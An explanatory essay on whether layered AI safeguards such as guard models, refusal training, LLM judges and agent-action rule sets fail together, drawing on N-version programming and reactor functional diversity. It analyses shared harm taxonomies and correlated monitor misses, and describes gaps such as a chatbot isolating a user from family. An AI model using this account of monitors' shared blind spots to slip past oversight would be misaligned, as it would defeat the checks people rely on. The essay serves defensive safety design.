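They combined five agent systems with 23 models, and asked each combination for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. These programs were more reliable overall than the students' programs, and 27 of them never failed. But on 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

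Changing the language or the agent often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 81 of the 146 in different languages and 87 of the 158 from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which inflated the single-program average. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures, so the improvement over a typical program is much smaller than the drop from 387 to 131.

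No group of three failed more than 419 times, and the programs in each language, counted separately, also had 419 joint failures. This is most likely because many of the programs got the same block of inputs wrong in the same way. When two programs in a group of three share that mistake, the majority vote returns the wrong answer.

Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs mistakenly calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly rejects them.

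### Is the specification to blame?

In their abstract, Ron and colleagues blame hard or ambiguous parts of the specification for many of the joint failures, and in their conclusion they go further and refer to specification weaknesses. Their own analysis of the faults supports only part of this. The circle conditions were hard but unambiguous. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity in two other conditions, where the specification doesn't say how to measure an angle and the choice of method changes the result in borderline cases. They attribute most of the remaining faults to ordinary coding mistakes.

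The largest shared failure in the experiment therefore occurred because many AI systems made the same programming error on a clear instruction. This agrees with what Knight and Leveson concluded about their students. It weakens any general claim that specifications cause most shared failures, and it means that better specifications alone wouldn't make layers fail independently. The experiment also gives some support to changing the model. All eleven programs by OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the acceptance tests ran without failure, so choosing a suitable agent did avoid the circle mistake.

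Not everyone accepts that the 1986 document was faultless. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2026) suggested that cheap AI-written code has moved the problem of correctness from the code to the specification. A correspondent had objected that the problem was always there, since the shared defects of the 1980s included boundary cases that the document had failed to spell out. Knight and Leveson's reading seems better for this task. The document didn't need to say that an angle of 180 degrees makes a straight line, because that is a fact of geometry that a competent programmer can look up.

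Harm policies have nothing like geometry to settle the questions they leave open. If a policy doesn't say whether a chatbot may encourage someone to avoid his family, no textbook contains the answer the policy's author would have given. This makes it harder to tell a reader's mistake from an author's omission, and more of the shared failures are likely to come from omissions. This is an argument by analogy, and none of these experiments tested it.

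These experiments could detect ambiguous or difficult requirements, but not clear requirements that were wrong. Knight and Leveson compared every program with a gold program written for the same problem, and Ron and colleagues used a reference program built to the same document. If the document had wrongly told programmers to ignore a certain type of missile, every faithful program and the reference program would have ignored it, and the researchers would have recorded a correct result. The low counts of specification faults are therefore no evidence that specification gaps are rare. Jones wrote in his *Shape of Code* article that he knew of no published study of how much a shared specification contributes to common mistakes. Kelly and Avizienis came closest, but one person wrote all three of their specifications.

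### Reactors that measure different things

Reactor engineers had reason to worry about wrong requirements, because a protection system must recognise a dangerous condition and shut the reactor down. Voas, Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a specification with an incorrect temperature threshold. Three separately written programs that follow it will all fail to act at the right moment.

Functional diversity deals with this by giving the second channel a different job. One channel might trip the reactor when the temperature is too high, and another when the pressure is. The two use different instruments and, where possible, rely on different physical laws to detect danger. If an accident raises both temperature and pressure, the pressure channel will then shut down the reactor even if the temperature threshold is wrong. Equipment can be diverse in the same way. Backup power can come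 from batteries and a diesel generator, and a reactor can have both shutdown rods and water containing boron.

Canadian regulations required two independent and diverse reactor shutdown systems. In a 1996 draft guide, the regulator warned that using software in both could undermine their diversity, and recommended functional diversity, separate sensors and differences in timing. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted a more procedural rule. Applicants had to show, for each event in their safety analysis, that the design was diverse enough to cope with every common failure they could postulate, including software design errors. Aircraft makers also varied the task itself. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, built by different manufacturers to different functional specifications.

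Bishop reaches much the same conclusion in his review. He values N-version programming partly because several teams scrutinise the specification and expose its ambiguities and omissions. But the whole system remains vulnerable if the requirement is wrong, and further versions may then produce only "high conformity to the wrong specification". He suggests that it might make more sense to diversify the whole system, for example with a functionally diverse protection system. He still thinks separate programs are useful where the requirements are well established and there is no real alternative way to do the job, as in railway interlocking, which prevents signals from sending trains into conflict. For safeguards, the equivalent would be a harm that everyone defines in the same way, where a company gains more from a second model than from a second policy.

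The circumcircle mistake is another reason to vary the task. The programs failed together because they all had to solve the same awkward geometry problem. A second channel that didn't need that calculation couldn't have made the mistake, whichever model wrote it. Different requirements can therefore protect against shared difficulties as well as shared omissions.

Littlewood and Strigini reject the common claim that functional diversity makes channels fail independently. Engineers derive both specifications from one understanding of how the plant behaves, and if that understanding is poor for some rare accident, both channels may be wrong about it. Two channels can also share a lower-level weakness if they use the same software library or the same method of cleaning up sensor signals. Both channels are also always built from a shared statement of what the system is for.

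### When two specifications disagree

Although specifications often caused trouble, Bishop doesn't recommend routinely writing several, because they may not be equivalent. He expects engineers to use one good specification method unless they can show mathematically that the diverse specifications mean the same thing.

The objection makes sense for systems that vote, because voting only works if correct programs give the same answer. Suppose two trains approach a junction, and it is equally safe to stop either one. One correct program may stop the first train and another the second, and a voter that settles each signal separately could combine the two plans. Designers avoid this by making the programs agree at fixed points in the calculation, but each of these points gives the programmers less freedom to differ. This is why the UCLA specifications contained so much of the design.

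A group led by C. V. Ramamoorthy used a second specification to test the first, and still ended up with a single requirement. They had both specifications written independently in a formal language and checked mathematically whether the two were consistent. Any difference pointed to a possible error, which they could repair before anyone wrote the programs.

Majority voting also discards the benefit of a broader requirement. For example, a reactor might have two channels that monitor temperature and one that monitors pressure. If an accident raises only the pressure, the pressure channel signals a shutdown, but the other two outvote it.

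Shutdown systems therefore tend to work differently. In Canada's CANDU reactors, two diverse computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, and either can stop the reactor even if the other detects no problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that when either channel can act alone, there is almost no constraint on how each implements the common requirement. The channels still need a common purpose, but their specifications can call for different measurements and different decision rules.

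Bishop's figures show the advantage of needing only one fault-free program. If each program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, a voting group of three has a 97% chance of masking any fault completely, while a pair that shuts down whenever its two programs disagree has a 99% chance of being safe. If each program's chance is only 50%, the figures are 50% for the three and 75% for the pair. The calculation assumes that faults arise independently in each program, so a wrong requirement that both follow would cancel the advantage.

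Most safeguard stacks resemble the shutdown system because any one layer can act alone. If the company in Daniel's case gave only its monitor an extra category, the whole benefit of the second specification would come from the monitor disagreeing with the other two layers. Bishop's objection would apply in full only if the company combined its layers' decisions by vote.

Equivalence still matters, though, because when any layer can block, the stack enforces the strictest policy on each subject. Littlewood and Strigini point out that two specifications may both meet the general requirement while nobody knows exactly when either will cause a needless shutdown. Such a shutdown means lost electricity for a reactor operator, and the equivalent for an AI company's users is a refused request. Permissions are especially easy to lose this way. If a company lets verified security testers ask for break-in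 techniques, the permission works only if every layer that can block such a request includes it.

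## Do the layers around today's AI systems share one specification?

Whether a case like Daniel's gets past a whole stack depends largely on where the layers got their policies. The clearest evidence comes from guard models whose developers publish their taxonomies and training methods. Many of these taxonomies come from one of a few public lists, although developers change what the categories cover more often than the shared names suggest.

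### How a policy text becomes a layer

MLCommons, an independent organisation that runs AI benchmarks, has documented the path for AILuminate, which grades chatbots on the same twelve hazards that are on the list in Daniel's case.

According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons began with a written standard that defines, for each hazard, what a response may and may not contain. Three suppliers wrote test prompts to fit it, 12,000 for a practice set and 12,000 for an official set, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. MLCommons then collected several AI systems' responses to practice prompts and hired two companies to label them. Three raters judged each response against the standard, and the majority decided. MLCommons used those labels to fine-tune the AI models that grade responses, so the same standard shaped the prompts, the labels and the graders.

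The standard instructs raters to judge by the policy alone, "regardless of personal views and beliefs". This keeps them consistent, but it also stops them from correcting the policy. Raters must accept medical advice that comes with a disclaimer, and they are told not to judge its accuracy. If a chatbot told a mother to give her toddler an adult dose of a painkiller and added that she should check with a doctor, even a rater who was a nurse would have to mark the response as acceptable, and the evaluators would learn to do the same. MLCommons acknowledges that the benchmark ignores inaccurate medical advice, as well as hazards not on its list, such as bias.

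MLCommons also didn't want to rely on a single evaluator, which might favour systems from its own developer. It combined several evaluators after considering guard models such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as well as general-purpose language models. This is a sensible defence against favouritism, but it doesn't help in the toddler case, because every evaluator applies the same rule about disclaimers.

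The list influences refusal training less directly. MLCommons gives developers a practice set and a separate grade for each hazard, to help them fix weak spots. A developer who trains a chatbot to improve those grades is therefore training it on the twelve hazards. *SalamahBench* (2026), a paper on an Arabic safety benchmark, reports that the MLCommons taxonomy has been used in alignment techniques and safety datasets as well as safeguards.

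Developers who lack real examples generate them, and they also start from the list of harm categories. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) describe how they built part of the training data for a guard model at the Chinese company Ant Group. They extracted keywords from the policy for each fine-grained risk in their taxonomy, so a harm without a category had no keywords to start from. They then had one model write harmful prompts and responses around those keywords and another write harmless counterparts. They discarded any example that got a different label when they annotated it again.

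### Why a matching test cannot find the gap

AILuminate's score is the percentage of responses that violate its standard. A chatbot that talks people out of seeing their families would have few violations counted against it for this, if any, because no prompt is designed to elicit that behaviour. Each test is also a single prompt and response, so the benchmark never includes three weeks of conversation.

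Such a test can be misleading. In the earlier example of a 5% gap, three layers that share a policy miss 5.10% of all harmful cases, but only 0.1% of the cases in a test drawn from that policy.

Choosing by test score can also lead a company to the worse stack. Two layers that share the policy miss 1% of the test cases, while a pair whose second layer has its own policy misses about 1.3%, because the test includes some harms that the second policy leaves out. Across all harmful cases, however, the pair with different policies misses fewer. If the test also measured false alarms, and a conversation like Daniel's were labelled safe, a monitor that correctly flagged it would lose marks.

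Meta acknowledges in *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the documentation for the third version of its guard model, that each guard follows its own policy and can be expected to do better on tests that match that policy. Meta tested Llama Guard 3 on an internal set built for the MLCommons taxonomy, which it had also used to train the model. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.939 on a measure that combines misses with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4, which had only been given the taxonomy in its prompt, scored 0.805. Meta concludes that the industry needs common standards. A common standard would make guards easier to compare, but anything it omitted would be missing from every guard and every test.

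### Guards that follow MLCommons

MLCommons drew up the first version of its taxonomy in ten weeks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that its working group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed twelve outside experts from civil society. The group then compared the result with 17 other taxonomies and found similar categories. The taxonomy therefore inherits whatever the earlier ones had in common, including their omissions. The group expected to update it often.

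Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023, before the MLCommons hazard list existed, but optimised Llama Guard 2 for the policy that MLCommons had just announced. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists eleven categories for that version, with no mention of defamation or elections. Llama Guard 3 covers thirteen MLCommons hazards, including those two, plus Meta's own category for abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs. Llama Guard 4 has the same fourteen categories.

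The same Llama Guard model can serve as two layers in a stack. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a hosted version of Meta's documentation, recommends the model for checking users' prompts, the chatbot's replies, or both, and describes checking both as additional security. Checking replies does add information, since a harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful reply. But both checks use the same model and the same fourteen categories.

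Other developers have matched their data to this family. *PolyGuard* (2025) presents a guard for 17 languages trained on 1.91 million examples. Many of these came from WildGuardMix, an English dataset with its own risk taxonomy, and *PL-Guard* (2025) notes that the PolyGuard team automatically converted WildGuard's categories into Llama Guard's. SalamahBench uses the MLCommons categories to stay compatible with other benchmarks.

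The small classifiers have no label for elections or disinformation, which shows how a question left undecided in a standard becomes a gap in the classifiers based on it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted a public standard because verdicts under a home-made list can't be compared across systems. They left out those two subjects because they considered the part of the MLCommons standard that covers them, a hazard beyond the twelve, still unstable. Llama Guard 3, which labelled their data, does have an elections category.

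However, specifications with a shared lineage can still draw different boundaries. Under AILuminate, the reply giving the toddler's painkiller dose is acceptable because it includes a disclaimer. Llama Guard 3's definition of specialised advice covers any response containing specialised medical advice, with no exception for disclaimers, so read literally it would flag the reply. A company that tuned its chatbot on AILuminate and put Llama Guard 3 behind it would have some specification diversity without having planned it, but might also annoy users by blocking ordinary health questions.

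### Two 2026 guards with one source

S-Eval, a 2025 safety benchmark, has a more detailed taxonomy of 28 categories in nine dimensions. The policies of two 2026 guard models come from it.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a guard from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team used S-Eval's categories instead of writing a new standard, because a proprietary one might introduce its own biases and inconsistencies. They combined training data from many public datasets, with S-Eval's as a key foundation, and had a large language model relabel everything under those categories. A more capable model checked the labels.

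Sometimes the new label reversed the original, from "safe" to "unsafe" or vice versa. The team filtered out some of these samples, which made up about a tenth of the data, to give the model a more consistent target. Many were probably labelling errors. But some must have been cases where another dataset followed a different specification, and deleting those removes evidence of that specification from the guard's training data.

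In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) use S-Eval's taxonomy as their guard's "constitution", the rules it must apply. They mainly want to stop guards from reasoning correctly about a harm and then giving the wrong verdict. To train against this, they give a teacher model the constitution, a text and the correct verdict, and ask it to explain the verdict. A judge then scores whether the explanation applies the constitution properly and whether the verdict follows from the explanation. They train the guard only on examples that score well.

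The constitution therefore guides both the explanations and the check on them. If a dataset labels a conversation unsafe because of a harm that S-Eval doesn't name, the teacher has no rule to cite, so its explanation would probably score badly and the example would drop out. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but they say they don't assume the constitution is exhaustive and that incomplete policies may still cause failures.

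A company that stacked these two guards would have two training methods but only one list. The teams also overlap, since three of ConsisGuard's authors worked on S-Eval.

### Five experts, one taxonomy

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that a single guard model struggles to learn the very different boundaries of, say, hate speech and cyberattacks. Their system, RouteGuard, instead uses five small expert models, for agent safety (harmful actions by AI systems that use tools), cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router reads each conversation and sends it to the experts whose subjects seem relevant, or to none if it looks harmless.

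All five were trained on GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations that Mo and colleagues drew from nine datasets, including S-Eval's. The datasets used different taxonomies, so the researchers merged overlapping categories, leaving fifteen, and had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic independently relabel each conversation. They accepted the label when all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which was the case for 20,133 conversations. Human annotators labelled the other 12,327 using definitions of the same fifteen categories.

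Mo and colleagues used models from three vendors to offset each provider's biases. This works for harms on the list. If a conversation contains an unlisted harm, all three models may well label the conversation safe, and because they agree, the case doesn't go to the human annotators.

Each of RouteGuard's experts covers its own subjects, and Mo and colleagues trained it to return nothing when a conversation breaks only another expert's rules. At most one expert therefore covers any given harm. The paper's appendix assigns fourteen of the fifteen categories to experts and omits the fifteenth, terrorism and organised crime. This may be a slip in the write-up, but a developer could easily make the same mistake when dividing harms among experts. A known gap is easier to repair in this design, because a developer can add an expert for the new harm and update the router without retraining the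 others.

In the same experiments, Mo and colleagues tested how well eight models from the Llama Guard (Meta), ShieldGemma (Google) and Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) families could tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 77% before further training and from 87% to 89% after training on GuardZoo. Much of the early spread came from testing guards under a policy they hadn't learned, and similar scores don't prove that the models make the same mistakes. But the training did pull all eight towards one set of labels, however much the vendors' ideas of "unsafe" differed at the start.

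Anthropic also divides Fable 5's classifiers by subject, so the classifiers at that stage still check a cybersecurity request against one specification, however many there are. A list of a developer's layers, such as the one OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6, isn't enough to show whether its refusal training and monitors follow the same text, since any number of layers can apply one policy.

### Where the lists differ

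Some vendors use different taxonomies. Meta left competitors' models out of its published results for Llama Guard 4 because they typically follow different policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources of several guards' policies. ShieldGemma's six categories come from Google's own responsible AI toolkit, for instance, while OpenAI's moderation model concentrates on US law. SalamahBench's developers also note that many organisations keep definitions that differ from the MLCommons standard.

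Specifications differ for good reasons. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces a guard for the gaming platform Roblox, points out that a model built for a general audience may be too strict for adults in private and too lax for children. The paper's benchmark has 23 categories. MLCommons also allows for differences. It presents its physical and non-physical hazards as a minimum, expects some companies to be stricter, and lets companies switch off the categories for sexual content and specialised advice where these don't apply.

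The table compares four taxonomies on harms that at least one of them might miss. "Not named" means no category's name or published description mentions the harm. For GuardZoo, the comparison uses only category names, although the annotators had fuller definitions.

| Harm | Llama Guard 4 (14 categories) | AILuminate 1.0 (12) | S-Eval, as used in YuFeng-XGuard (28) | GuardZoo (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
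| False information about how to vote | Own category | Only as electoral advice without a disclaimer | Not named | Perhaps, under misinformation |
| Copyright infringement | Under intellectual property | Under intellectual property | Not named | Own category |
| An AI agent misusing its tools | Code interpreter abuse only | Not named | Not named | Own category |
| Cruelty to animals | Under violent crimes | Under violent crimes | Not named | Own category |
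| Defamation | Own category | Own category | Own category | Not named |
| Helping students cheat | Not named | Not named | Under social ethics | Perhaps, under non-violent unethical behaviour |
| Discouraging someone from seeking mental health care | Not named | Not named | Under mental health | Perhaps, under mental health crisis |
| Cutting a user off from family and friends | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

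All four taxonomies cover violence, self-harm, hate, sexual content and hacking, so for these harms a second taxonomy adds little except a different boundary. They differ on narrower harms, where no one list has consistently better coverage. S-Eval has the most categories but omits copyright, which both of the shorter MLCommons lists include.

The last row depends on how broadly someone reads the definitions. AILuminate forbids responses that encourage psychological abuse, as an example of a non-violent crime, and an attentive rater might stretch that to cover a chatbot that isolates its user. Llama Guard 4's definition of the same category leaves out psychological abuse. S-Eval mentions social exclusion, but as a form of cyberbullying. It also has a broad category for content that violates widely accepted moral standards, which a model could apply to almost anything, including Daniel's case.

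These differences matter only if they remain in the finished layers. When developers merge datasets, as the teams behind PolyGuard, YuFeng-XGuard and GuardZoo all did, they translate other people's categories into their own. Bai and colleagues did the same for SingGuard, and they relabeled ambiguous cases, keeping only those on which several models agreed. Each team did this because a model can't learn from contradictory labels. As a result, a guard may be trained on nine datasets with nine views of harm but learn only one view.

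SingGuard is also the strongest exception to the pattern, because its users can replace its default taxonomy of more than 80 fine-grained risks with their own rules. They supply the rules when they run the model, and it checks the content against each rule in turn. The drawback, Bai and colleagues write, is that under a given set of rules, "uncovered risks may still be labeled safe". YuFeng-XGuard accepts new rules in a similar way, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to edit Llama Guard 4's categories in its prompt.

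A company that deploys guards like these decides how much its layers share. If it gives all three the same list, it has a single specification, whatever the vendors intended. If it keeps the default settings of Llama Guard 4 and YuFeng-XGuard and lets either one block, it has two lists. One names copyright infringement, and the other names discouraging people from seeking mental health care. The company would still have to write its own rule against a chatbot isolating its users.

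## How much does changing the model help, and how much does changing the instructions?

A company that stacks Llama Guard 4 and YuFeng-XGuard with their default settings uses two different models and two different harm lists. If the pair catches more harmful cases than two copies of either guard would, the company can't tell which difference was responsible. Researchers have compared many models under the same instructions, and some have given one model different instructions. Nobody appears to have varied models and instructions separately and counted the harmful cases that got past every layer.

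The closest comparison involves AI agents, which can have tools that let them delete a company's database with one command. Developers add checks that must pass before an agent's proposed action runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often several of these checks miss the same dangerous action.

### Two judges, or one judge and a set of rules

One of Yang's layers was a set of 174 rules, each a text pattern that matches suspicious commands. The others were judges, general chat models that read the proposed action and answered "allow", "warn", "block" or "review" (refer the action to a human). The judges all had nearly the same prompt. Yang tested every layer on 560 actions that should be blocked.

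Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, each missed 10.5% of these actions. (An older version, Opus 4.8, answered almost half of the Opus batches.) The two judges missed the same 29 actions (5.2%), compared with the roughly 1.1% expected from independent errors. The rules alone missed more, 13.4%, but the rules and Opus both missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their errors were independent.

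Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, the number is

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of cases. If both miss the same 1% of cases, n is 2 and the stack works like two independent layers. If both miss the same 5%, n is 1.3. If both miss the same 10%, n is 1 and the second layer adds nothing. When one layer is much more accurate than the other, n stays above 1 even if their misses overlap completely, so Yang gives the lowest possible n for each pair.

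Any two judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. The minimum was always close to 1 and never above 1.17. All four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the rules reduced that to 2.

These figures count an action as missed if a judge refers it to a human, which suits a company with nobody to review it. The choice matters because one judge, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 actions. If referrals count as caught, the four judges together miss only 5 actions, and the rules reduce that to 2. Yang found that switching between the two ways of counting reversed five conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that referred the most actions.

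Choosing a judge from another vendor helped little. Pairs that included a DeepSeek model were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. The choice of model did affect how well a single layer worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 actions and Sonnet 5 missed 95, although the two runs also differed in how Yang submitted the cases. With Sonnet 4.6 in the panel, pairs of judges were still equivalent to only 1.20 to 1.37 layers.

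### Rules written for the wrong cases

Of the 560 actions, 87 came from a set that covers areas the default rules did not target, such as cloud accounts, networks and software supply chains. The rules missed 46 of these (52.9%), compared with about 6% of the other actions. The judges did not share this specification gap. Together, the rules and any one judge missed one to three of the 87 if referrals count as caught, and one to seven if they do not.

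A weak layer can therefore contribute little even when its errors overlap little with its partner's. Yang points out that a layer that misses half the cases lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are independent.

Yang also tested an extra pack of rules for cloud systems. It cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing new when combined with any three of the judges. All four judges had already caught almost every action that the new rules added. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the actions on its own, did catch a few that a trio of judges had missed. The cloud result rests on fewer than twenty actions that the rule layer newly caught, but it shows that rules for familiar cases can improve a layer's score without improving the stack, so a developer should write a second specification around the first layer's misses.

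### Three explanations for the same result

Yang's experiment cannot show how much of the rule layer's success comes from its separate instructions, because the rules also work differently from the judges. The rules match text, while the judges are language models. A judge can recognise a dangerous command that no pattern describes, and a pattern can catch a command that a judge wrongly concludes is safe.

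The rules also had an advantage because their developers had tuned them on a collection that supplied 129 of the 560 actions. The rules and a judge never both missed any of those 129. When Yang ran the layers on 558 risky commands from another research team, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rules and a judge were then only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though they still overlapped less than the misses of two judges did.

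The remaining explanation is that some cases are hard for every layer, which Eckhardt and Lee showed is enough to make separately built versions fail together. Yang measured difficulty by checking which cases the other layers also missed, and estimated that it accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failure, depending on which layers were used and how referrals were counted. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found the same problem in a seven-layer stack. No pair of layers had failures that matched detectably more closely than those from two runs of the same test on the unprotected model, and differences in difficulty explained much of the remaining association.

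Separating these explanations requires holding either the instructions or the model fixed while changing the other.

### Different models with the same instructions

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All the judges scored material such as essays and chatbot replies against identical criteria. The researchers took the 84 wrong answers that one decision model, Jev, had given most confidently across seven sets of material, and checked how three language models from different vendors had judged the same cases. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and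 48%.

One possible cause is that the criteria omitted something. The human raters worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read a rewritten version. On essays by English learners, the human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36% of their ratings, while Jev and the three language models did so in at most 4% of theirs. The human raters may have learned conventions for awarding high marks that were missing from the criteria.

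Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and the Decider's results count against it. Using the same criteria, the Decider scored the essays about as accurately as the raters predicted one another's scores. A different model can therefore sometimes make up for missing instructions, although this one had been trained on human ratings, including those for another of the test sets. Rao and Callison-Burch also consider shared training data and overly literal reading as possible causes, and say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data.

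The rest of the evidence on shared errors also comes mostly from judges that had the same task and instructions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters, and this number barely changed across three wordings of the prompt. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that a panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. These figures are based on all votes, right and wrong, so they are not directly comparable with Yang's, which count joint misses.

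*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors match more closely when the models share a developer or an architecture, and also when both are accurate. A company that buys the two best models available may therefore get a pair that fails together unusually often. However, Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, combined monitors that look for sabotaged code and found no detectable benefit from pairing a monitor with a similarly skilled one from another model family.

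*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* looks for a better predictor of shared errors than the vendor's name. The researchers collected ordinary answers to open-ended questions from 38 models. If a compression program shrinks two models' answers much further together than separately, the models share patterns in how they write. After removing the effect of how often each character occurs, they compared this similarity with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On all ten, models with less similar writing patterns gave the same wrong answer less often. The excess agreement fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance. Similarity in meaning did not help predict shared errors, with excess agreement of 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other.

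The relationship is weak, with a correlation of about −0.22 once the models' ability and similarity in meaning are held constant. Nobody has tested whether choosing models this way improves a safeguard stack. The benchmarks also use questions with known answers, and every model received the same ones. They can show which models make different mistakes on a clear question, but not whether different models would catch a harm missing from the policy.

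### The same model with different instructions

An experiment in *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) comes closer to that situation. Its monitors read another model's reasoning as it works through a problem and stop it at the first faulty step. The full prompt listed nine types of error, such as calculation errors, missing constraints and reasoning loops, in which the model repeats itself without making progress. A reduced prompt omitted the list and the request to name the type of error. The researchers ran both prompts on four models and measured how often each monitor identified the first faulty step.

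| Monitor model | All errors, no list | All errors, with list | Reasoning loops, no list | Reasoning loops, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 87% | 2% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67% | 84% | 60% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79% | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 69% | 60% | 62% |

Listing the error types in the prompt raised Gemini's overall score by 24 points and its score on reasoning loops by 92. Gemini could evidently recognise a loop but didn't treat it as an error until the prompt named it. This may be because the monitor's task was to judge logical correctness, and a model that keeps writing "wait, hold on" has not made a false statement. Gemini wrongly flagged about 1% of 193 correct chains of reasoning with or without the list, so the gain did not come from flagging more of everything.

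The table also shows that, without the list, changing from Gemini to gpt-oss-20b raised the score on loops from 2% to 90%, almost as much as adding the list did. Overall, the best and worst models differed by 16 points without the list and 18 with it. A stack of two models with the reduced prompt could therefore have caught most loops if one of them was gpt-oss-20b. But a developer who had not thought of loops would have had no reason to choose that model to catch them.

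A more detailed prompt can also hurt performance. With the list, GPT-4o's score on inconsistencies fell from 92% to 72%, even though inconsistency was one of the nine types listed. Naming an error does not always help a model find it. Gemini, for example, found 42% of missing constraints with the list and only slightly fewer, 40%, without it.

The experiment is limited as evidence about safeguard stacks. The test contained only the nine listed types of error, so it shows how much instructions help when they match the test. The researchers scored each monitor separately and did not report how often two monitors missed the same error. The experiment also tested errors in reasoning rather than harmful requests, though the distinction between listed and unlisted categories applies to both.

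Changing how strict a safety policy is also has a large effect. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked judges to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe under a strict policy and then under a lenient one covering the same risks. Switching to the lenient policy reversed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect, reversing at most 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt.

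If a company paraphrases one policy for its second layer, the two layers will disagree on a few verdicts, but for reasons unrelated to what the policy says. Making the threshold stricter or looser will produce many more disagreements, but they will be about borderline examples of risks that both versions name.

The best evidence that varying instructions helps a combination of layers comes from an earlier experiment that Jha summarises. Koran and colleagues made twelve code monitors from one model, GPT-4.1 mini, by changing its prompts and fine-tuning. Their best mixture of three improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same monitor did. Differences in prompts and training were therefore enough to produce a useful combination without changing the underlying model. But the monitors all had the same purpose, and because some differed in fine-tuning, the result doesn't isolate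 the effect of instructions.

### A two-by-two experiment

The missing experiment would build four kinds of two-layer stack, in which the layers use the same model or different models, and the same policy or different policies. Running all four on the same harmful cases would show how much each change reduces the joint miss rate, and whether making both changes reduces it more than making either alone.

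The earlier example of a 5% gap shows what such an experiment might find. As before, each layer misses 10% of the cases its policy covers, and the two policies' 5% gaps overlap by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that a model misses the same covered cases whichever policy it follows. The table gives the joint miss rate first if two models' errors on covered cases are independent, and then if they overlap about as much as Haiku's and Opus's did, with 5% of those cases missed by both.

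| Stack | Models err independently | Models overlap like Yang's two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same policy | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Same model, different policies | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Different models, same policy | 5.95% | 9.75% |
| Different models, different policies | 3.52% | 7.2% |

On these invented figures, a company that can make only one change should change the model, even if the models overlapped as much as Yang's judges. But the gap accounts for 5 points of the joint miss rate in both columns of the third row. The value of a second policy depends on how large the gap is and how much of it the second policy closes, and neither is known for a real stack.

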